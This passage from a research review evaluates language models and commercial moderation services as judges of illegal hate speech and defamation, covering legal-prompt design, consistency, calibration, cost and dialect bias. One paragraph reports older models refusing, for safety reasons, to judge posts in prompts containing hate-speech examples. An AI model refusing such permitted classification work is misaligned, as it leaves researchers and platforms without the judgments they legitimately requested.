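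A platform worried about fines might still prefer the one-line question to the tree. If the rates from the larger set held for the earlier example of 10,000 notices, 4,000 of them well founded, o1 with the one-line question would miss almost no illegal posts but lead to the removal of about 1,200 lawful ones. Mistral Large with the tree would lead to the removal of only about 90 lawful posts but miss 440 illegal ones. Although o1 with the one-line question would make more than twice as many mistakes, it would be cheaper for the platform if a miss cost more than about two and a half times as much as a wrongful removal.

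The other German test covers insult and defamation, sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) describes an entry in GermEval, a contest in which research teams run their systems on the same German texts. The team had 3,263 labelled tweets, about 13% of them criminal. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for criminal and lawful posts. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1.

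The best of the four open models in the main experiments, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, scored 0.73. It found 74% of the criminal tweets, but only 44.5% of its flags were right. That means it wrongly flagged about 14% of the lawful tweets, compared with 1% in the earlier example of a scan of all posts. In their best set-ups, the four models missed between 26% and 57% of the criminal tweets. A simple program that copied the label of the most similar earlier tweet scored 0.64, better than most runs of the smaller models, though it missed 64% of the criminal tweets. Its score suggests that many tweets in this collection could be labelled correctly from their vocabulary, but that approach would not help much with new topics or new insults.

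Gnadt and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, with its reasoning switched off. When the prompt gave only the section numbers and titles, GPT-5.5 scored 0.44, slightly below the score of about 0.47 that a program would have got by labelling every tweet lawful. The score rose to 0.72 when the researchers split the law into six questions and added examples with labels that were similar to each tweet. They made both changes at once, so the gain could have come from either. They conclude that such models are better suited to triage, where people check what the model flags, than to unsupervised moderation.

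The early reasoning model o1 flagged lawful posts about as readily as the general models did, so reasoning by itself did not fix the problem in that model. Models have improved a great deal since, and the scores probably understate what the best ones can do now. But without a test, nobody outside the companies knows whether a current reasoning model would call the Ruritanian post lawful or wrongly flag it with a more fluent argument.

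In *The Application of Large Language Models in Enforcing Prohibitions against Hate Speech*, Songailaitė, Pasvenskienė and Astromskis (2026) staged a moot court in Lithuanian, with separate model agents as plaintiff, defendant and judge. They conclude that carefully constrained models can reliably separate criminal hate speech from lawful speech, but that the output can't be used as evidence on its own because models invent content and their reasoning is opaque. The study deals with preparing a case after somebody has found the post, when there is time for both sides to argue.

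In *You Are Orthos*, Gradoni and Magnini (2026) had GPT-5.2 draft two opposing rulings, one for the user and one for the platform, in each of 45 real moderation disputes. The model did not have to choose between them, so the experiment tests legal argument under human rights law, not verdicts on illegality. A restriction on speech is justified only if it passes every stage of the proportionality test. In an earlier trial, however, a GPT-5 chatbot's ruling for the platform kept reasoning that made sense only in a ruling for the user, so it was structured like a legal analysis but did not follow the logic of one.

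### Four older models and ten ways of giving them the law

In *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) asked how much law a model needs in its prompt, and in what form. They tested Phi-3, Llama 3.1, Command R+ and Qwen 2 on section 130(1), using 150 posts from the 2022 dataset, whose creators wrote them to resemble real hate speech. Each post had labels from three legal experts, two lay people with a guide that broke the offence into steps, and three lay people without the guide.

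The prompts followed the levels of the German legal system. At the constitutional level, the researchers asked whether freedom of speech under Article 5(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, covered the post, and either named the article or quoted it. At the statutory level, they asked whether the post was criminal under section 130(1). Some of these prompts gave the section's number, its text or a simplified version. Others told the model to consider the group and the conduct first, or split the task into separate questions and passed each answer on to the next question. At the level of case law, the researchers added material from court decisions to the separate questions, either definitions (such as the threshold for incitement), decided examples (three that met the condition and three that did not), or both.

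For the Ruritanian post, the simplest of these prompts does not describe what section 130(1) contains, so the model must rely on its training. The fullest prompt includes the threshold the courts apply and cases that fall on either side of it.

The separate questions covered only the group and the conduct, so a post counted as criminal if it directed any of the prohibited conduct at a protected group, whether or not it could disturb the public peace. This matters for von Cossel's example of a post that insults ethnic Germans and calls for them to be wiped out. The post attacks a national group and calls for violence, but von Cossel argues that it is not criminal under section 130(1) because a majority population faces no realistic threat of exclusion. Lawyers contest that reading, but a checklist that omits the public peace leaves the issue out entirely.

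The researchers wrote six versions of each prompt and averaged the results. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each model and the experts.

| Content of the prompt | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1), name only | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Article 5(1), text | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Section 130(1), number only | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
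| Section 130(1), text | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Section 130(1), simplified text | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Text, with advice to consider group and conduct | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Separate questions | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Separate questions and definitions | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Separate questions and examples | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Separate questions, definitions and examples | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

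The experts reached a kappa of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.95. Lay people reached 0.48 and 0.76 with the guide, and 0.31 and 0.69 with only the statute. The best kappa for any model was 0.41, between those of the two lay groups. A simple classifier trained on the words of the posts reached 0.23, and more than half of the combinations in the table scored no higher.

Three of the four models did best with a prompt that only named a provision. With 150 posts, the margin of error on a kappa near 0.4 is probably between 0.1 and 0.2 either way, so the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The gap between 0.41 and 0.79 is too wide for chance to explain.

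Results from the newer German tests only partly agree on how to present the law to a model. Gnadt and colleagues got the best average result by splitting the law into steps, which helped three of their four open models. Von Cossel's long prompt made little difference. His tree, in which the model answered narrow questions and a program handled the logic, worked well with three models and badly with others. A platform that uses policy-as-prompt can't assume that a model will apply a statute just because the prompt contains it.

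### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Further checks by Ludwig and colleagues suggest that Command R+ and Qwen 2 were often not applying a partial knowledge of the law, although a kappa of 0.41 might give that impression.

In one check, the researchers asked each model whether freedom of speech covered a post and whether the same post was criminal under section 130(1). They counted two yes answers or two no answers as a contradiction, which would happen half the time if the answers were decided by coin toss. Command R+ contradicted itself in 60% of cases when the prompts only named the provisions, and in 34% when they included the text of the provisions. For Qwen 2, the figures were 27% and 38%.

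These rates are probably somewhat too high, because answering "no" to both questions can be consistent. An insult aimed at one person may fall outside free speech and be criminal under section 185 without being incitement under section 130. Answering "yes" to both is harder to justify, since a post that free speech protects cannot also be a crime.

The researchers also asked the models whether posts were criminal under the wrong sections of the law, such as section 123 on trespass, section 324 on water pollution, and section 1000, which does not exist. A model that understood the question would have said no almost every time, so its agreement with the experts on incitement would have been near zero. But Command R+ scored between 0.40 and 0.52 with the wrong sections, compared with 0.32 with the right one. It scored 0.52 with both the section on trespass and the one on freeing prisoners, which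 is higher than any model scored with the correct law. Qwen 2 scored about the same whichever section the prompt named.

The models most likely judged whether a post was hateful and ignored the section number. In a set made up of imitation hate speech and milder posts, hatefulness and illegality coincide often enough to produce a respectable kappa. When the prompt included the text of the irrelevant section, Command R+'s agreement fell to between 0.03 and 0.07, as it should. Qwen 2 still scored between 0.16 and 0.34, so even the text of the wrong law made little difference to its judgments.

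No comparable check exists for the 2026 models, although one would take few resources to run. GPT-5.5 scored poorly when given only titles, which suggests that naming the law was still not enough. The flags for Holocaust denial under section 130(1) suggest the same tendency to judge the topic before the provision.

In the remaining check, the researchers tested each part of the offence separately. Qwen 2 identified the target of a post fairly well (kappa 0.51) when it extracted the group from the text and the researchers compared its answer with a list. It also recognised calls for violence, with a kappa of 0.68 at best, while Command R+ reached 0.52. Agreement on the other kinds of conduct was close to chance, with kappas of at most 0.05 for incitement to hatred, 0.04 for insults, 0.06 for slander and 0.17 for disparagement.

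This pattern makes sense because a call for violence is usually clear from the verb. Whether a sentence stirs up hatred or only expresses rejection depends on a threshold that courts have set case by case, which is hard to infer from ordinary usage. Lay people had the same difficulty with incitement. The vermin post openly calls for driving people out of town, so even these old models might have judged it correctly. The Ruritanian post depends on the distinction between stirring up hatred and expressing rejection, which these models could not make.

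The models often refused to answer for safety reasons when prompts contained more examples of hate speech, which partly explains the low scores for prompts with examples. A platform that asks a general-purpose model to judge the worst material could get the same refusals, and would need a rule for handling posts the model won't judge.

### How far lawyers agree with each other

Testing a model against legal experts requires a correct answer for each case, which the experts don't always provide. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a holder of a master's degree in European law judged 100 English tweets under Greek, Italian and UK law. Other annotators had already labelled every tweet as hateful, so the three only had to decide which ones a prosecutor could take to court.

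The annotators' average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for UK law. Under Greek law, 52 of the tweets were judged prosecutable by at least one annotator, but only four by all three. One disputed tweet demanded the deportation of an unnamed "them" and carried a hashtag about building a wall. Two annotators found no clear racial motive in the words. The third considered the date, the political climate and the US-Mexico border wall, and judged the tweet prosecutable.

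The annotators also needed about three hours to study the laws and seven to judge the tweets, which is about four minutes of judging per tweet. In the earlier example of a burst under a three-hour limit, a reviewer would have 90 seconds per notice, little more than a third of that time.

Korre and colleagues then tested two models, Qwen 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 70 billion, both now several generations old. Each rated the tweets on a four-step scale from "not prosecutable" (0) to "prosecutable" (3). Without examples, Qwen 2 was off by 1.07 to 1.51 steps on average and Llama 3 by 1.42 to 1.94. A program that always answered "not prosecutable" would have been off by 0.76 for Greece and Italy and 0.68 for the UK. With examples and the text of the law, Qwen 2's average error fell to 0.57 for Italy. The large errors are failures of the models, but no model could have matched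 all three annotators on the Greek tweets, because the annotators disagreed with each other.

The low agreement probably overstates how uncertain the law is, because the three annotators worked with foreign statutes in English translation and none was a practising prosecutor. The experts in the test by Ludwig and colleagues judged one offence in their own legal system and agreed at 0.79. Even there, the final verdict is the difficult part. Korre and colleagues report that annotators of the same 2022 dataset reached kappas between 0.52 and 0.70 on the group and the conduct, but only 0.33 to 0.43 on whether a post was punishable, close to the figures for lay people.

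*A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, uses some labels supplied by prosecutors. Six public prosecutors from Germany's central office for internet crime, who handle reported hate comments every day, labelled 351 comments and reportedly agreed on all of them. This is surprising compared with the other figures, and may be partly due to shared office practice. Two groups of trained students and staff labelled another 839 comments. Before discussing their differences, the groups reached agreement of 0.61 and 0.81 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. The researchers dropped the comments on which the labellers still disagreed after discussion.

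The dataset also shows that people without legal training are poor at separating hateful comments from criminal ones. About 890 of the comments entered the collection because earlier annotators, the researchers' own search or a prompt to GPT-3.5 had marked them as probably illegal. At least 348 of those, or 39%, turned out to be lawful.

As a first benchmark, Kums and colleagues had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters sort comments into lawful speech or one or more of three groups of offences, giving it the most similar labelled comments as examples. With ten examples, it classified 83% of comments correctly. That fell to 60% when the prompt also described the groups. Here again the model did better by imitating decided cases than by following a stated rule. But the groups are broad, with insult and malicious gossip in the same one, so the 83% does not show that the model could name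 the right section in a statement of reasons.

*Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) collected eleven definitions of hate speech from Canada's Criminal Code, provincial and territorial human rights codes, and the rules of five platforms. Ten law students judged 488 posts from existing datasets of toxic and hateful comments, with at least three students per post. Only 22 posts (4.5%) met any of the definitions, and 28 were unclear. Sixteen of the 30 posts sampled from two of the datasets had been labelled hateful, but the students found no violations among them. The paper classes one post, which objected to lending money to people who could be deported, as discrimination but not as hate speech in the legal sense.

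To test models, Luo and colleagues added violations that the students had written or edited, along with many harmless posts. GPT-4 chose correctly between "yes", "no" and "unclear" 92.5% of the time, but its F1, averaged over the three answers, was only 0.41. Most of its correct answers were on harmless posts, which made up most of the test set.

GPT-4's explanations were weaker than its verdicts. For a comment that called women objects, it listed the Criminal Code's ban on advocating genocide among the provisions the comment broke, while the students identified wilful promotion of hatred. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a platform that copied its explanation would have wrongly accused the commenter of advocating genocide.

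### What the words of a post leave out

In the German and Canadian tests and in the one on Greek, Italian and UK law, the models received the text of a post and almost no context, though lawyers often need more. Kums and colleagues describe a Nazi-era slogan against communists that the experts left in the lawful class, because only the author's profile and history could show whether it signalled support for the far right. Another comment praised the killing of police officers, and the students could not decide whether it was criminal without knowing whether its author meant a recent crime and had made similar statements. The audience also matters, because the public-peace condition depends on it.

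Intent and irony are even harder to judge. Somebody may repeat a hateful sentence to condemn it, and readers may need the previous message in the thread to see that it is a quotation. A dataset of isolated posts either leaves such cases out or labels them from their words alone. A model that agrees with such a label has matched the annotators' guess about the context.

Defamation shows the problem most clearly, because the verdict can depend on facts outside the post, such as those found in bank records and witness statements. Suppose someone writes that a town's mayor took money from a builder. Under section 186 of the German Criminal Code, the statement can be a crime if its truth cannot be established, and under section 187 if the author knows it is false. The labelling scheme that Gnadt and colleagues worked with therefore stops without a verdict when a post makes a factual claim. They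 counted these posts as "not punishable" because the contest allowed only two answers, so a model that left every false accusation of bribery online would score perfectly on them. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) includes one team's prompt for the same task, which instructs the model to apply criminal law rather than personal feeling but gives no guidance on how to handle the truth of a claim.

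For opinions, the scheme has the annotator weigh the target's honour against free expression. For example, criticism on a matter of public interest is usually lawful, while abuse intended only to degrade is not. When these signals conflict, a judge has to weigh the circumstances, but the scheme omits that step. Prosecutors also usually pursue insult and defamation only at the victim's request, so a platform that scans for these offences will flag posts that the victim may have been content to ignore.

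Platforms can also give a model information that these researchers did not: the explanation from the notice, the thread, the account's history and, where time allows, a reply from the poster. This information might help a model judge posts more accurately than it did in the tests, especially where context matters. It might also make the model less accurate, since the explanation comes from someone who wants the post removed and may be lying about the facts. None of these tests measured either effect, and a two-hour deadline leaves little time to ask the poster for a reply.

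## Tests of consistency, rule-following and speed

Users can expect a first-line judge to reach legally correct verdicts, decide the same post the same way twice, and follow the platform's rule as written. Article 16 of the DSA requires "non-arbitrary" decisions on notices, so an erratic judge can put a platform in breach even if many of its verdicts are right. But consistency is little evidence that verdicts are legally correct, since a program that deleted every reported post would be consistent and predictable.

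### Seven systems, identical sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave the same sentences to seven systems. Two were moderation endpoints, ready-made services from OpenAI and Mistral that return a score and a flag. Four were general models that are now several generations old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The seventh was Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity.

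Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of about 55 hostile phrases. Most ended with one of 70 calls for hostility, exclusion or harm. These combinations produced 958,500 hateful sentences, and the researchers added about 380,000 neutral or positive ones. Every group received the same set of hateful sentences, so any difference in a system's average scores for two groups comes from the groups' names.

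On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's endpoint gave the hateful sentences an average of 0.94, Mistral Large 0.80, GPT-4o 0.57 and Perspective 0.51. Scores varied least for attacks on sexual orientation, gender and race, and most for groups based on education, class or a shared interest, such as animal rights activists. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average ranged from 0.42 (OpenAI's endpoint) to 0.94 (Mistral's).

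These gaps somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because a score of 0.5 can mean different things in different systems. Judging by what they flagged, Mistral's endpoint had a cut-off of 0.629 and OpenAI's had one of about 0.40. Comparisons within one system avoid this problem. OpenAI's endpoint gave the same hostile sentences an average of 0.81 when they were about Christians and 0.42 when they were about "woke people", so many of the sentences about "woke people" must have fallen below its cut-off. The general models had no fixed cut-off, and the score at which their answer changed to "hate speech" varied with the group.

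Hate speech laws deliberately protect some groups and not others, so a lower score for "woke people" than for Christians may match a legislature's choice, whereas a gap between two religions would be much harder to defend. The researchers also gave the systems no definition of hate speech, so the results describe the standard a platform gets if it writes no rule of its own.

The systems disagreed most on positive sentences. Mistral's endpoint scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. When a sentence praised Black people but named them with a slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored it at least 0.86 and OpenAI's endpoint scored it at most 0.14. The test can't show which system was closer to the law. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are working on comparisons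 with human perceptions and US legal definitions of unprotected speech.

Synthetic sentences are also easier to judge than real posts. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F1 of 0.92 for existing moderation models on a synthetic set of hate speech. On the paper's own benchmark, which merges ten collections of human-labelled text, OpenAI's moderator scored 0.77 and Meta's Llama Guard 0.74.

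A model the team trained on the merged data reached 0.89, but its lead is hard to interpret. Merging reduced ten sets of rules to one label, "safe" or "unsafe". All 48,823 training comments from one collection are safe, and 98% of those from another are unsafe, so a model can score well by identifying a comment's source. Since the labels never change, the benchmark also can't test whether a model would follow a different rule.

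### The same rule in different words

Palla and colleagues tested how much the wording of a policy affects a model's accuracy. They worked with moderators at a music platform to label 2,115 playlist requests from users, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, sort the requests under several versions of one policy. The model was most accurate with a version that used sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one.

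Two other versions of the prompt, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had nearly the same accuracy (78.9% and 79.0%), but the model gave them different verdicts on some of the same requests. Two prompts that are each wrong 21% of the time can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 42% of requests. A platform that compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, though one prompt would block users whom the other let through.

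Palla and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models did worse when the relevant passage moved within a long prompt, and were sensitive to capitalization and spacing.

Newer models seem more consistent when the prompt changes. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and tested models including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, which newer versions have since replaced. Some prompts contained only the names and short descriptions of the violations. Others added the reasons behind the policy, the detailed rules with their exceptions, or both. From one prompt to another, 95% to 96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same.

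Despite that high figure, the detailed rules cut the number of flags roughly in half. Both can be true because violations are rare. If a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts under a short rule and 40 of those under a detailed one, 96% of its verdicts are unchanged, yet half of the users flagged under the short rule would have kept their posts under the detailed one.

Majumdar and colleagues also asked two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which rules they had relied on. Half of the policy's 177 rules never appeared in Gemma's answers. When the two models disagreed about a post, they usually cited different parts of the policy. For instance, Gemma would call a post rude and Qwen would apply an exception. They also often labeled the same adult content differently, so the statement of reasons a user received would depend on which model the platform used.

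### Running the same test twice

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. If the software picks answers at random according to those probabilities, verdicts vary from run to run. Platforms can avoid this randomness by always taking the most likely answer, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the verdict in a close case.

Three bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, all from June 2026, tested small models on versions of HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to probe hate speech detectors. Santos (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a 2024 model. When it judged the sentences one at a time and always gave its most likely answer, two runs matched on 98.2% of them. At that rate, about 216 notices in a burst of 12,000 would get a different result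 on a second run. Processing the sentences in groups of 32 made the runs repeatable.

Santos then simulated picking the model's answers at random. Two sets of verdicts produced this way agreed on 95.8% of the sentences when the prompt contained no definition of hate speech. Agreement fell to 95.2% with Reddit's rule in the prompt and to 93.4% with two articles of Bulgarian criminal law. A platform that always takes the most likely answer would see less variation, but the drop suggests that the statute made the model less certain.

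*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a fast decision model, which returns a score and writes no text, on marking answers against a checklist. The test was repeated five times. In one set of answers, 2.9% of the verdicts changed at least once, and all of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A language model in the same study agreed with its own earlier verdict on only 71 of 82 items, but that was a small spot check on different material. None of these figures measures how often a current large model would contradict itself on real notices.

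Platforms can also create inconsistency by putting several posts in one prompt, which is cheaper than repeating the policy for each. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that a model's verdict on one post then depends on the others. This is hard to reconcile with a duty not to decide arbitrarily, since the other posts have nothing to do with the case.

### Rules that allow what the model learned to see as harmful

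Criminal law permits much ugly speech, so a model that applies it has to leave up posts that its training taught it to treat as harmful. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested this ability with 2,000 texts and four sets of rules, for comments on a news livestream, chat during esports matches, shopping reviews and a programming forum. Each set allowed anything it did not forbid. The esports rules banned gender insults and certain kinds of hate and discrimination but allowed other insults, while the shopping rules banned every insult.

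The test covered more than 20 models, most from 2025. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules but only 0.51 under the esports rules, so about half of its flags in the esports chat were on permitted text. Dong and colleagues conclude that models react more to offensive words than to the rule they are given.

Two features of the test weaken that conclusion. Narrow rules leave fewer violations to find, which alone lowers precision. The answer key also came mostly from a vote among three language models, and people decided only the cases where all three disagreed.

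Bunovska (2026) used a cleaner design in the second Delft thesis, *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, working out the correct label for every sentence separately under each of six definitions, including Bulgarian and Croatian law and the policies of Meta and Reddit. Bulgarian law, for example, does not list gender or sexual orientation, so a sentence attacking women counts as hateful under Meta's policy but not under that law.

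Bunovska used two older models with about 3 billion parameters each, Flan-T5-XL and Qwen 2.5. Adding the text of the Bulgarian law to the prompt changed 10% of Flan's verdicts and 5% of Qwen's, and most of the changes were corrections (91% and 84%). But both models still wrongly flagged more than half of the non-hateful sentences. The share fell from 66% to 54% for Flan and from 82% to 77% for Qwen. Meta's long policy made Qwen slightly worse.

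In the third thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) found that the same legal text had opposite effects on two models' false-positive rates. Compared with a short basic definition, Croatian law raised Llama 3's rate from 43% to 47% and lowered Qwen 2.5's from 31% to 21%. Qwen also missed more of the hateful sentences, 18% instead of 5%. Dragomir kept the original labels under all seven definitions, so some of these misses may be correct readings of a narrower law. That doesn't explain the errors on counter-speech, where Llama wrongly flagged at least two-thirds of the sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, under every definition.

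The Delft models are far smaller and older than the best current ones. Newer models are probably better at following rules that conflict with what they already treat as harmful, but it is unclear how much better, because the Bluesky test used a policy that largely matches what models already treat as harmful.

### Accuracy against time and cost

Dong and colleagues tested whether letting a model reason before it answers improves its performance, by running two models from 2025 with reasoning switched on and off. The table gives the models' scores for finding every violation in a text and for following the four sets of rules.

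| Model | Finding every violation (macro-F1) | Following changed rules (average F1) | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 without reasoning | 0.57 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning | 0.47 | 0.65 | 70.0 |
| GLM-4.5 without reasoning | 0.58 | 0.57 | 4.6 |
| GLM-4.5 with reasoning | 0.52 | 0.55 | 11.2 |

The paper describes reasoning as potentially counterproductive, and it did make both models worse at finding every violation. The results in the second column, which is closer to applying a statute, are less clear, as DeepSeek V3.1 gained 0.05 and GLM lost 0.02. DeepSeek's scores need particular caution because it was one of the three models that voted on the answer key.

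This may be partly because, according to *LPG* (2026), a model that reasons freely tends to skim the policy and fall back on the idea of safety it learned in training. The paper's own system must instead go through three fixed stages, beginning with the intent behind the text.

Several 2026 studies of guard models, which screen what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots reply, also found little benefit from reasoning. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a reasoning guard took about 10 seconds per verdict, while a guard that returned only a label took 68 milliseconds and was more accurate on replies. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared versions of one model with and without reasoning and concluded that, on standard moderation tests, reasoning did not improve accuracy enough to justify using it. The paper adds that operators can still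 audit a written chain of reasoning, and a platform could also draw on it for the statement of reasons.

Larger models don't necessarily catch more harmful content either. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, from small specialised guard models to general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best systems of both types caught 93% to 96% of harmful chatbot prompts and replies, and the specialised ones were typically about five times faster. But Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline prompts, so their test shows that a small model is enough for plain cases and doesn't cover posts that are rude but lawful, like the Ruritanian one.

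Majumdar and colleagues provide the best figures for real posts. On 1,000 random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60, the open model Gemma 4 had 0.52, GPT-5.6 had 0.41 and Bluesky's own system had 0.22. Only about 27 of these posts broke the rules, so each miss lowers a model's recall by almost four percentage points, and the ranking could easily change with another sample. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, all four models they compared scored 0.92.

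Running one of the two commercial models over all 4,000 posts cost $17 to $63, or roughly 0.4 to 1.6 cents per post. A burst of 12,000 notices would therefore cost about $50 to $190, a tiny fraction of the cost of 2,000 hours of human work. Scanning a million posts would cost about $4,000 to $16,000 a day, so a platform scanning that many daily has good reason to use a smaller model. With the full policy in the prompt, Gemma processed 49 posts per minute, images included, on the researchers' equipment. At that rate it would need about four hours for the 12,000 notices, so a platform facing a three-hour limit would have to run at least two copies.

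### Sending the hard cases on

Routing combines the two kinds of model. A fast model judges every post, and a slower model or a person decides the cases where the fast model isn't confident. If the fast model takes 68 milliseconds per post and the slow one 10 seconds, as in the guard study, sending all 12,000 notices to the slow model would take 33 hours on one machine. If the fast model decides 10,000 and passes on 2,000, the job takes just under six hours, and two machines can meet a three-hour limit. *AdaGuard* (2026) builds a form of routing into a single model, which predicts how difficult each rule will be to apply to a text and writes out its reasoning only for the hard ones.

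All this depends on the model knowing when it is likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. One common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the two in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. A result of 0 is perfect.

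Santos found Llama 3 badly overconfident. To make its probabilities fit the labels, the raw scores behind them had to be divided by 3.1 when the prompt had no definition and by 4.3 when it included the Bulgarian law. After this correction, a stated confidence of 99% becomes about 81% without a definition and 74% with the law. Some of the larger drop with the law may come from the labels, because Santos kept HateCheck's originals, which count attacks on women as hateful even though the Bulgarian articles do not cover them. Still, a platform that accepted every verdict above 95% confidence as final would let through far more mistakes than it expected.

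Shrinking the scores corrects the percentages but leaves the cases in the same order, from most to least certain. When a platform can review only a fixed number of posts, that order determines which ones it reviews. In the earlier example, 100 reviewers had time for 1,800 of the 12,000 notices. Suppose the model is wrong on 1,200 of them. If its confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, the 1,800 least certain cases contain about 180 errors, and reviewers miss the other 1,020. If the model is usually unsure when it is wrong, those cases might contain 900 errors, and reviewers would miss 300.

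Passing a case to a bigger model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found the fast and slow judges "wrong in the same places", at least when marking answers. A model that confidently mistakes hostility for incitement would decide the Ruritanian post without passing it on, and a larger model that makes the same mistake would confirm the error even if the post reached it.

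To find such errors, a platform needs people to check a random sample of the verdicts that the fast model settled alone. If 300 of those 10,200 verdicts are wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about nine errors and take 50 hours to review at ten minutes per verdict.

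## Tests for bias across languages, dialects and speakers

A random sample of verdicts shows how often a model is wrong overall, but it can miss a higher error rate on one group's posts. If 3% of a platform's posts are in Arabic, a sample of 300 contains about nine of them, too few to reveal a problem. Researchers therefore test the model separately on particular languages and groups of speakers.

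Tests across languages, dialects and speakers detect different failures. A model may understand a language poorly because its training data contained little of it, and then it removes lawful posts and leaves illegal ones up. It may understand a sentence well but treat dialect grammar or a reclaimed slur (an insult adopted by the people it targets) as a sign of abuse, which adds false positives. It may also judge the same words differently depending on who seems to have written them. More training text helps with a language the model handles poorly, but it may do little for African American English, since models already handle English best.

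### Matched pairs

To isolate the effect of a dialect, researchers use matched pairs, two versions of a post that have the same meaning and differ in one feature. "He isn't doing anything wrong" and "He ain't doing nothing wrong" differ only in grammar, so if a model flags only the second, the grammar is the reason. Comparing ordinary posts by two groups of users can't isolate this effect, because the groups may write about different things.

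Suppose a researcher writes 500 harmless posts in standard English, rewrites each in a dialect and runs all 1,000 through a model, with these results:

| | Dialect version flagged | Dialect version passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Standard version passed | 45 | 430 | 475 |
| Total | 60 | 440 | 500 |

The false-positive rate is 25/500 = 5% for standard English and 60/500 = 12% for the dialect, a gap of seven percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 55 pairs with different verdicts. In 45 of them only the dialect version was a false positive, and in 10 only the standard English version was, which gives (45 − 10)/500 = 7%. With 500 pairs, the margin of error on the gap is just under three points either way.

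A researcher could also report that the model is 2.4 times as likely to flag posts in the dialect, which sounds worse, but the same ratio would describe rates of 0.05% and 0.12%. A report of a false-positive gap should also include the false-negative rates, because a model that flagged all 1,000 posts would have no gap.

### Five commercial services in 2024

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and to the Perspective API between March and August 2024. All the text was in English. The services return scores for fixed categories, so the results do not show how a model would apply a platform's own rule.

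The table gives the error rates on two of the four datasets. HateXplain consists of short posts with explicit language, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and hints.

| Service | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hateful posts missed | Implicit: harmless posts flagged | Implicit: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
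| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service flagged at least 40% of the harmless posts in the explicit set. On the implicit set, OpenAI's service and Perspective missed more than half of the hateful posts. Some of these errors come from the cut-off scores, which a platform can change. Text length also matters. On a set of longer news comments, Amazon's service flagged 7.5% of the harmless comments and missed 8.1% of the hateful ones.

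The errors affected some groups more than others. In one test set of 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues also used matched pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they named a majority or a minority group. Most names of minority groups raised the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, enough to lift a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above a cut-off of 0.5. Names for Latino people usually lowered it slightly. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

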